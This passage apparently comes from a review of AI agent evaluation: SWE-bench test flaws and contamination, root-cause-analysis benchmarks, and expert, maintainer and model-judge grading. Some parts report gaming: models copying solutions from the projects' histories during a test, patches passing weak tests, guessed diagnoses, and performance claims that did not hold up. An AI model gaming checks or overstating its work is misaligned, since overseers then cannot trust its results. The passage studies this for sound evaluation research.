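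Shayanfar and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches with the reference solutions. The patches were larger on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. The FeatureBench patches may be smaller because an agent can pass without restoring the documentation, or because the tests miss parts of the feature. The researchers did not test the same tasks with and without hints, so the comparison cannot show how much the hints mattered.

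### Tests that are too narrow

Tests that are too narrow reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the issue never mentioned. Screening reduced this problem in SWE-bench Verified but did not remove it. Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading agents had all failed, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

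In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, which it had helped create. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, a higher figure than the earlier one.

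That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because they had caused trouble. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no correct solution can pass the tests for those 82, and the other problems are all sound, an honest agent can score at most 83.6%.

An agent that scores 90% has passed 450 of the 500 problems, including at least 32 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the original fixes, including names or error messages that the issues left out. It may also have guessed correctly, since a flawed problem is not always impossible. If each of the 82 allowed two equally plausible readings and the test accepted only one, guessing would pass about 41, and an otherwise perfect agent would score about 92%. A score slightly above 83.6%, the share of problems without flaws, is therefore weak evidence of contamination. A score close to 100% would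 be hard to reach without memory of the fixes or some other access to the answers.

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, below this ceiling, so the score alone did not show contamination. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The models could easily have seen the fixes in training, since the projects are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Reproducing some fixes does not show how many points memory added to a score. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better.

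OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its 731 public tasks, which are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The benchmark takes code from projects whose licences restrict reuse, and its fixes are longer, averaging 107 lines across four files. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

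In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to how the benchmark's builders drew tasks from real projects, which left many tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. According to NeuronFeed, agents ran tests and read files to find suspicious tasks, and five engineers then independently reviewed each one. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* notes that the most common fault was a hidden test stricter than the request.

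About 219 of the 731 tasks (30%) are broken, which leaves 512 sound ones and an apparent ceiling of 70%. The best score was already 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which must include at least 75 broken ones. But an agent could pass some broken tasks without any memory of the answer, because human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of tasks, or about 69, covered too little. These could account for most of the 75, although some may also reject correct work, since reviewers often found several faults in the same task. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test. The excess over 70% therefore can't be used to measure contamination.

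### Tests that are too weak

Weak tests let incorrect patches pass. In one SWE-bench issue, a function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, failed to fit a curve to two columns of data when values were missing. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hidden test covered only data with gaps in both columns. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but the function still fails when only one column has a gap, because the lengths then differ.

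UTBoost looks for such cases automatically. A language model writes extra tests, and UTBoost runs them on both the reference fix and an agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers check whether the patch is wrong. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

The team also found an error in the part of the harness that reads the log of each test run and extracts the names of the tests. It misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task it recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Fixing this exposed another 79 wrong patches in Verified. Across Verified and a 300-task subset called Lite, the two repairs revealed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes. The repairs changed 24.4% of the rankings on Verified and 40.9% on Lite, although scores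 moved little. The leading agent's score on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which put it level with the second.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, searched much harder for weaknesses. A language model first wrote tests for code that the reference fix affects but the original tests never reach. It then wrote deliberately wrong versions of the fix that still passed the existing tests. Three models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the reference. If a wrong version passed, the model added a test to catch it, and if an equivalent version failed, the model loosened the test responsible.

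The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all 30 changed rank. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

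The Django password task shows how evaluators can make a test too narrow when they strengthen it. The reference fix converts the password to text before putting it in an environment variable, which must contain text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is a number. This is a real defect if someone has set a numeric password. But the request, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call the new test an extra requirement.

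The researchers checked for this problem by hand, found new tests that were tied to the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. If those 53 tasks keep only their original tests, the new tests reject 15% of the patches and scores fall by 11.2 points on average. The inflation is large either way, but its exact size depends on one team's inspection of its own tests.

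SWE-ABS's figures also show how uncertain the level of a score is when tests both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. If all of SWE-ABS's rejections are right, the leading agent's accepted patches solve 62.2% of the 500 tasks. The agent may also have solved some of OpenAI's 82 flawed problems and failed only because of the tests. If it solved all 82, that would add 16.4 points. Its true success rate could then lie anywhere between about 62% and 79%, and the official score of 78.8% is at the top of that range.

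Tests for harder tasks were no better. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, strengthened tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. Yu and colleagues chose the 150 tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, so the drop would probably be smaller over the whole benchmark. Even perfect tests would check only how the code behaves, while maintainers also judge whether they want to keep it.

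### Rankings that give out before the tasks do

The order of agents with neighbouring ranks was mostly noise both before and after SWE-ABS corrected their scores, so the changes of rank don't show that the new order is more accurate. Dong and colleagues, whose rescoring of programming contests appeared earlier, tested this using the SWE-ABS verdicts. Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

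The correction helped more with comparing larger groups. Under the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, but the leading group shrank to five agents under the stronger tests. Better tests can therefore show which agents belong near the top, even if they can't rank those agents.

In September 2024, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinguishable groups. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one group. Agents next to each other in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but the benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. Each agent solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks, and together they solved 91%, so they were failing on partly different tasks. Recording only a pass or fail for each task gave too little information to rank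 the agents by those differences.

More tasks or repeated attempts would help. Graded scores are harder to add, because Dong and colleagues found no quantity to grade in the tests for 30 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Evaluators can also choose programming tasks that allow a graded score instead of only a pass or fail. SWE-fficiency asks agents to make existing code run faster and compares the gain with an expert's. The agent beat the expert in about 36% of the runs that Dong and colleagues rescored, which a pass mark at the expert's level would not have shown. But SWE-fficiency's official average gives so much weight to failed tasks that it could not separate the seven models, while pass-or-fail scoring at the expert's level sorted them into four groups.

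## Root-cause analysis: diagnosing failures in running systems

Engineers can test a code repair by running the repaired program, but they can't test a diagnosis this way because it is a claim about something that has already gone wrong. *Root-cause analysis* is the search for the fault that started a chain of failures. Most tests of it use *microservices*, systems built from many small programs (services) that send one another requests. When one service breaks, those that depend on it may fail too, so a customer can see an error several steps away from the fault. To find the fault, engineers read the system's *telemetry*, which includes logs (messages from each program), metrics (measurements such as processor load over time), and traces (records of how a request passed from service to service).

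### Why a diagnosis is harder to grade than a repair

Hidden tests can accept any repair that works, but to grade a diagnosis, the evaluator has to know the cause beforehand, and the evidence may fit several causes. An overloaded processor, a slow network and a wasteful loop in the code can all make a service slow. The answer key lists only one of them, even if nothing in the agent's data distinguishes them.

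An agent can also be right by chance. A diagnosis is often just the name of a service and a type of fault, and many tests list the possible answers so that a program can compare the agent's choice with the answer key.

People may disagree about the cause of a real incident. Suppose an engineer shortens a time limit on Monday, and nothing fails until Friday, when a backup slows the database and requests start to exceed the limit. One investigator could blame the time limit and another the backup, because undoing either would have prevented the failure. *TRACE* points out that finding the cause can take expensive expert work and still leave doubt.

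### Breaking a working system on purpose

*Fault injection* avoids the dispute. The evaluator starts with a system that works, breaks one thing and records that change as the ground truth. For example, in *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a tool that overloads processors and delays or drops network traffic. They also entered wrong settings by command and put typical bugs into the services' code. Altogether, they produced 57 types of fault.

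An injected fault doesn't always cause a failure. These systems run on Kubernetes, software that places programs on a group of machines and restarts any program that crashes. If the evaluator stops one machine from accepting new programs, Kubernetes may use another. Wang and colleagues therefore checked each fault after injecting it, and kept a case only if the fault was active, the component was failing in the expected way and any expected effect on users had appeared. If a check failed, a language model revised the plan, up to three times. Of 800 planned faults, 46 never produced a stable failure that could be diagnosed.

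In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), Fang, Zhang and colleagues drew faults at random within broad categories and injected them into TrainTicket, an open-source imitation of a railway ticketing site with 50 services. They kept a case only if users would have noticed more errors or longer waits. This left 1,430 of 9,152 injections, or 16%, because the system had absorbed the others. The filter ensures that there is something to diagnose, but it also removes subtle faults that degrade a system without an obvious effect on users.

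Evaluators also define the cause as whatever fault they recorded injecting. That definition can't be used to decide whether the time limit or the backup was to blame in the earlier example, because injecting one fault into a healthy system doesn't create that kind of incident. Wang and colleagues say their cases leave out simultaneous faults, delayed effects and contradictory observations.

### Faults that were too easy to find

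A test can be easy even when the cause of the failure is known to the people who built it. Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, to find out how much skill the existing public tests required. It raises an alert when a metric exceeds its usual range, when a service takes several times longer than normal, or when the log contains many words such as "ERROR". It then blames the service with the most alerts.

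The table compares it with the published method Fang and colleagues chose for each dataset. The figures are *top-one accuracy*, the share of cases in which a method's first choice was the faulty service.

| Dataset | Published method | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|
| RE2, Online Boutique | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| RE2, TrainTicket | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| RE2, Sock Shop | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| RE3, Online Boutique | 0.00 | 0.30 |
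| RE3, TrainTicket | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| RE3, Sock Shop | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Nezha, TrainTicket | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Eadro, TrainTicket | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Eadro, Social Network | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| AIOps-2021 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

SimpleRCA won on seven of the eleven datasets. Six of these wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics, while SimpleRCA also uses logs and traces. The extra data gave it a clear advantage on the RE3 datasets, where most of the faults are code errors that show up in the logs. But SimpleRCA also came close to methods that use more than metrics, and Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's lead to overlap between its training and test data.

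Counting alerts worked because the service that the evaluators had broken was usually the only one with strong symptoms. This was true in 68% of 737 existing cases. In another 18%, no service had strong symptoms, which made the fault nearly impossible to locate. Only 14% had stronger symptoms somewhere other than the source, which is what makes diagnosis difficult in practice.

On the 1,430 new cases, eleven published methods averaged a top-one accuracy of 21%, and the best reached 37%. Picking one of the 50 services at random would be right only 2% of the time. High scores on the older tests therefore did not carry over to faults that spread. The methods were specialised programs, so we can infer little from these scores about how a language-model agent would do.

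Averages over several systems can also mislead someone choosing a method. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between methods by their scores on all the systems except one, then checked the choice on the system left out. The chosen method was the worse one on up to 5 of 11 subsystems, by as much as 24.8 percentage points.

### Recorded data, live systems and replayable snapshots

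Evaluators also have to decide how the agent gets its evidence. The simplest way is to give it recorded telemetry. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The agent is given a half-hour window and the number of failures in it, and has to identify the component where the failure began, the start time, the reason, or some combination of these. A typical request asks for the component and reason behind a failure in the market between 9:00 and 9:30, and the answer might be one copy of the shipping service and an overload from disk reads.

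The agent gets a point only if every requested item is right, with a tolerance of one minute for the time. The request lists all possible components and reasons to avoid disputes over wording, so the chance of guessing correctly depends heavily on the question. The telecom failures have only five reasons, so a random pick would be right about a fifth of the time. A random time within the half-hour would be right about once in fifteen attempts. The market failures involve 44 components and 15 reasons, so a guess at both would have to choose from 660 possible pairs.

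The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of the cases by writing programs to search the data. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran the same agent with the newer GPT-5.2. Their per-system results add up to 74 of 335 cases solved, or 22%.

Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from not knowing the system. Gopal and Krishnan had a model compare failed diagnoses with the correct answers on one installation of the market and write rules for telling its faults apart. With these rules, their own diagnostic system solved 28 of 78 cases on a second installation, up from 11 without them. Rules that the model wrote using only the names of the faults and metrics raised the number to 15. An engineer on call usually knows how the system normally behaves, so a test that withholds this knowledge is less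 realistic in that respect, even though its data come from large systems.

Recordings are easy to reuse, and they give every agent the same evidence. But the agent can search only the files that someone else chose to keep, and it can't run a new check on the system, such as testing whether one service can currently reach another.

AIOpsLab and ITBench use live systems instead. They start the services, inject a fault and let the agent investigate. This is the closest of the three designs to an engineer's situation, and the only one in which an agent could also try a repair and see what happens. But Wang and colleagues explain that the same fault can be milder or more severe each time, depending on traffic, available capacity and requests that services are already retrying, so a better score may just reflect an easier version of the fault. Evaluators can average over repeated runs, but for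 each run they must rebuild the system, warm it up, inject and confirm the fault, and clean up afterwards. Testing eleven models once on each of 754 faults would take 8,294 runs.

Cloud-OpsBench is designed to be both interactive and repeatable. Wang and colleagues injected each of 754 faults into a live system once. They then ran twelve diagnostic tools on everything relevant and stored the outputs, which averaged 599 per case for Online Boutique, a small demonstration shop, and 1,708 for the larger TrainTicket. During the test, the agent chooses a tool and a target, such as the recent logs of the payment service, and receives the stored output. Different agents can therefore investigate exactly the same incident in different ways.

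| | Recorded data | Live system | Replayable snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | OpenRCA | AIOpsLab, ITBench | Cloud-OpsBench |
| What the agent examines | Files of past telemetry | A running system | Stored replies to diagnostic commands |
| New questions to the system | No | Yes | Only if someone stored the reply |
| Trying a repair | No | Possible | No |
| Same evidence for every agent | Yes | No | Yes |
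| Cost of another run | Low | High | Low |

The snapshot contains only stored replies, so if the agent asks for anything else, it receives an error or an empty result. That could mislead it, because an empty result can be a real clue, for instance when a crashed program has stopped writing logs. The agent also can't restart a service to see whether the problem returns, which is a common diagnostic test.

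### When a correct answer lacks evidence

Two agents that name the same correct cause get the same mark, even if one traced the failure and the other guessed. In one Cloud-OpsBench case, for example, the 90th-percentile response time of the shop's product catalogue had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,004. The agent checked the alerts, the status of the running programs, the error logs and the configuration, but the logs contained no relevant errors. It then correctly answered that someone had put an artificial delay into the catalogue's code.

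But the agent had never opened the code. The function that lists products contained an instruction to wait three seconds, which the agent could have found with two more commands. What it had read did not clearly distinguish this cause from others on the list of possible answers, such as a slow network connection or a loop that wastes processor time. A slow network would also cause long waits without error messages. If that had been the cause, an engineer who followed the agent's reasoning would have searched code that had no fault.

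To detect such answers, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that would establish the cause in each case. In a different incident, requests to the shop's shipping service reached no program. Kubernetes forwards requests to programs with a certain label, and the forwarding rule specified `shipping_service`, but the program was labeled `shippingservice`. The agent had to establish that no program was receiving requests and that the two labels differed. It could show the difference by looking up each label separately or by reading one configuration file that contains both.

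One agent found that no program was receiving requests and saw the label in the rule, but never checked the program's own label. It had fully established the first of two points and half of the second, so its evidence score was (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, below the 1 required for the evidence to count as complete. In the slow-catalogue case, the score was one third.

GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68% of cases on both Online Boutique and TrainTicket. Its evidence was incomplete for nearly half of those correct answers on Online Boutique (33.1% of all cases) and 43% on TrainTicket (29.4% of all cases).

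Only some of these diagnoses were guesses. Many engineers would accept the shipping diagnosis, because the stray underscore is easy to notice. Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incompletely supported runs from GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent had stopped after seeing a revealing log message or event, without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence was still ambiguous and the agent had in effect guessed. In the other 5, the agent had proved the cause in a valid way that the annotators had missed. If GPT-5's runs followed this pattern, it guessed in about 7% of its Online Boutique cases, far fewer than the 33.1% that were correct but incompletely supported.

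Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, collected all the required facts but still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases. The harness also affects how often a model collects complete evidence. In a separate comparison with a larger limit on tool calls, the model GLM-5.1 did so in 68% of Online Boutique cases with a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and in 83% with the coding harness Codex. Its accuracy rose only from 81% to 86%, so a test that recorded only answers would have missed most of the improvement in evidence collection.

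Other researchers grade the route by which a fault spread. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, argue that labels for the root cause alone reduce much of the task to pattern matching. They start from a known, injected fault and reconstruct, step by step, how it led to the visible symptom. The grader can then check the links between services as well as the service where the fault began. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), *OpenRCA 2.0* reports that agents identified a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. *Beyond Fault Localization* found a similar gap with hand-annotated paths.

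The same thing happens with code repairs. *DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, an analysis of coding agents that found that 0.5% to 23.2% of runs that passed the tests, depending on the model, had reached the correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process. A patch reached this way at least works, but a diagnosis has no such value on its own, because someone still has to decide whether to act on it and would check the evidence to do so.

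Grading the evidence reintroduces human judgment, however, because people must agree on what counts as proof before the grading can be automatic. In Cloud-OpsBench, two experienced auditors reviewed the required facts for every case, a third settled their disagreements, and the team revised 9.4% of the annotations.

### Cases that the data cannot settle

An answer key can give the true cause of a failure even when the agent's data don't reveal it. When Xu and colleagues built OpenRCA, they had three engineers check whether the telemetry revealed the recorded cause of each of the 412 failures they had selected. They removed 77 cases, or 19%, because data were missing, no cause could be found, or the data supported a different cause from the one recorded. Scoring agents on all 412 would have meant marking some good diagnoses wrong and asking for others that nobody could make from the data.

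Labels can also be incomplete, in which case an agent that correctly reported an unlabeled fault would be marked wrong. Fang and colleagues left the GAIA dataset out of their comparison because its logs showed many injected faults that were missing from its labels.

Traversal, a commercial vendor, argues in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that some of the cases left after OpenRCA's filtering still lack the evidence needed to identify the cause. Gopal and Krishnan examined this more systematically on 70 market cases. They gave a model the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading there. If it found one, they attributed the original mistake to faulty reasoning, and if not, to ambiguous data. Of the items agents had to identify, the reason for the failure was the one they most often got wrong and also had the largest share of ambiguous cases.

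This method probably undercounts the ambiguous cases. In 69 of the 70 cases, the faulty component showed some abnormal measurement, but other components may have too. Someone who already knows which component was faulty can build a plausible chain from evidence that would not have singled it out. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count as a minimum. Two engineers largely agreed with the model's labels, but they also knew the answers, so their agreement does not remove the problem of hindsight.

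The way a recording was made can also make good practice count against a system. Gopal and Krishnan's system had a rule that favoured the earliest abnormality, since causes come before effects. When they deleted the rule, solved cases on one market installation rose from 11 to 19 of 78, and the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. Xu and colleagues present the failures as real-world ones, but Gopal and Krishnan describe them as injected. They suggest that the faults follow one another so closely that the start of a half-hour of data often still shows the previous one. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison rests on a single run. If they are right, an agent could lose points for a habit that would help it in a system with fewer faults.

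*TRACE* describes the underlying conflict as between three requirements. A case must be solvable, meaning that the data reveal the cause. It must be non-trivial, so that matching a familiar pattern is not enough. It must also be realistic, with correlated measurements and misleading background changes. *TRACE* reconciles these requirements with the acceptance check described earlier, which keeps only cases whose visible data distinguish the cause from other possible causes.

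The approach is easier to apply to digital advertising, the subject of *TRACE*, than to a large computer system, because a simulator generates all the data. The agent receives a database about an advertising campaign whose results have changed and must choose among twelve explanations. For some explanations, it must also identify the affected group, such as mobile users in the United States. Claude Opus 5 was fully correct in 68.6% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 56.5%.

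Even accepted cases can be hard to tell apart, since the check establishes that the data contain a difference but not that an investigator would notice it. For example, a fall in an advertisement's quality and stronger competition both raise the cost of a click and reduce the share of viewers who click, but only the fall in quality should also make the advertisement appear less often. A model trained on these tasks failed to recognise a fall in quality in 46 attempts, and in 24 of those it gave competition as the cause.

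One of the twelve explanations is that nothing happened beyond ordinary fluctuation. In OpenRCA, by contrast, the agent never has to decide whether there was a failure, because it is told how many to find. On 20 cases in *TRACE* where this was the right answer, Claude Opus 5 correctly reported no cause in 87% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. During the trained model's final stage of training, its overall score rose from 63.7% to 75.7%, but its score on these cases fell from 76% to 49% because it more often reported a cause that didn't exist.

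### Incidents that nobody planted

A test built from real incidents usually takes its ground truth from the report that engineers wrote afterwards. The report is prose, so the grader has to decide whether the AI's diagnosis means the same thing as the engineers'. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) criticises the common practice of scoring the two on how similar they are in wording or general meaning, because a partly wrong diagnosis can still score highly.

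Grading a diagnosis by word overlap can favour the wrong answer. Suppose the engineers' report reads, "Checkout failed because the payment service ran out of database connections." One agent writes, "Checkout failed because the payment service ran out of disk space." It repeats 9 of the report's 11 words but names the wrong cause. Another writes, "Orders timed out since the pool limit for payments was set too low." If the "pool limit" is the cap on database connections, this agent is right and has also explained why they ran out. Its answer shares only "out" and "the" with the report, so a grader that counts shared words would score the first answer much higher. A model judge could recognise the paraphrase, but it would still be grading against any mistakes in the report.

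OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test built from 20 bottlenecks that arose in the company's own research and engineering. Each one held up specialists and delayed a major project by at least a day. The agent receives code and records from the affected work and has to explain problems such as a sudden loss of performance, a strange measurement during training or a subtle bug.

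The scores are hard to interpret from outside OpenAI. With 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, so a small difference between two models could come from a single problem. OpenAI keeps the problems private, which helps to prevent contamination from the public internet. But this also means outsiders can't check whether the records contain enough evidence to identify the cause, whether the accepted explanations are right, how strictly the grader treats alternative explanations, or whether internal discussions of the problems reached a model's training data. OpenAI's engineers presumably stopped investigating once their fix worked, and a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

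## Grading by experts, rubrics and model judges

Experts, or AI models standing in for them, grade qualities that hidden tests and answer keys can't measure, such as whether other programmers will understand the code next year or whether a legal memo is persuasive. These graders often disagree with one another, so evaluators have to measure the graders' reliability as well as the agent's performance. Software illustrates the problem well because people can review patches that hidden tests have already graded.

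### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its work with the original developers' tests. The agent passed these tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

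METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches, each from a different task, and asked whether the project could merge them as is. None could be merged. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems such as brittle code. One of the four did not implement the core function correctly, despite passing.

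METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken, so most of the work was already done. The estimate is rough, however, and the people who made it did not maintain the projects. Both projects also set higher standards for tests and documentation than many commercial projects do.

### What maintainers accept

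For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 by people, and METR did not tell them which were which. They either accepted each patch or requested changes.

All 47 human patches had been merged years earlier, but maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

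Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is a special case of the correction for grading errors given earlier. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a merge rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%, not the 50% that the adjustment gives. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But even if maintainers accepted only 55% of good patches, the average gap would still be about 16 points, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is.

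Fussiness about details does not seem to explain the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. METR also applied a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. Some of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults, while others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code.

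The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

METR says its results do not show a basic limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run before a review, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for the models of late 2026.

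The evidence on trends is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) later compared patches from an older and a newer model from each of two companies, using two programs that look for security and maintenance problems instead of human maintainers. They included only tasks that both of a company's models had solved, which left 71 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 56 for DeepSeek's models. The newer models solved more tasks, but the researchers found no significant difference in these problems between the older and newer models' successful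 patches. This measure is narrow, because one of the programs usually showed no difference at all between two patches, and neither program can replace a maintainer who knows a project's habits.

### Whether a merge is the right standard

Projects accept agents' work much more often in practice than METR's maintainers did. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined agent-written changes that reorganised existing code and found that projects had merged 73.5% of them. Developers can discard bad attempts before submitting anything and revise a patch after criticism, so these changes are not a random sample of what agents produce. Many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from a standard code checker.

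Maintainers can also accept a claim that nobody has checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged patches that agents had promised would make code faster. Eighteen delivered the promised kind of improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of 28 merged patches with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show that the patch had helped.

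Reviewers also treat work differently when they know an AI wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing when the author was an AI, and 21 when the author was a person. Knowing who the author is may therefore affect a grader's score, which is why METR hid this information.

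In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) rejects human review as a standard. He argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, and that agents should take over routine reviews. His essay contains no new experiment, and his evidence that agents are capable enough includes their high scores on SWE-bench, the kind that METR's maintainers discounted. But he also cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers seldom catch deep logical errors and mostly help to keep code maintainable. This fits the other evidence that maintainers notice unreadable or misplaced code that tests don't check for, but can miss a failed speed improvement that timing the code would reveal.

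### Blind comparison by professionals

Outside software, there is often no test to compare with the expert's verdict. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with files, and the finished product the professional delivered. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours.

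To grade a model's work, another expert in the same occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranks the products. This removes the need for an answer key, because the expert only has to say which of two sales plans, for example, is better. But each comparison took over an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine for each model on each task, from three attempts with three graders each. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, for every model tested.

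Removing the labels did not fully hide the authors. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals' work. A comparison shows which product is better but not how good either one is, so a product that loses may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to review GPT-5 products that had lost. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the human product after all. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker.

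The 23% also shows how much experts disagree. To measure this, the researchers gave each verdict a number *H*: 1 if the expert preferred the model's product, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average of

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If every pair of products has a right verdict, there are no ties, and experts err independently and equally often, then two experts who are each right with probability *q* agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 0.708 gives *q* ≈ 0.82, so a single expert would be wrong almost one time in five. Errors of this kind largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

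Some of the disagreement between graders may reflect different preferences rather than error. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Accountants may disagree about whether a clear spreadsheet with a small mistake is better than an ugly one without it. More graders would show how common each preference is, but would not reveal a right answer.

### Replacing the experts with models

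OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Evaluators check such a judge by having it grade work that experts have already graded, then comparing how often it agrees with the experts to how often they agree with one another. OpenAI's judge agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions as before, it would be right about 74% of the time.

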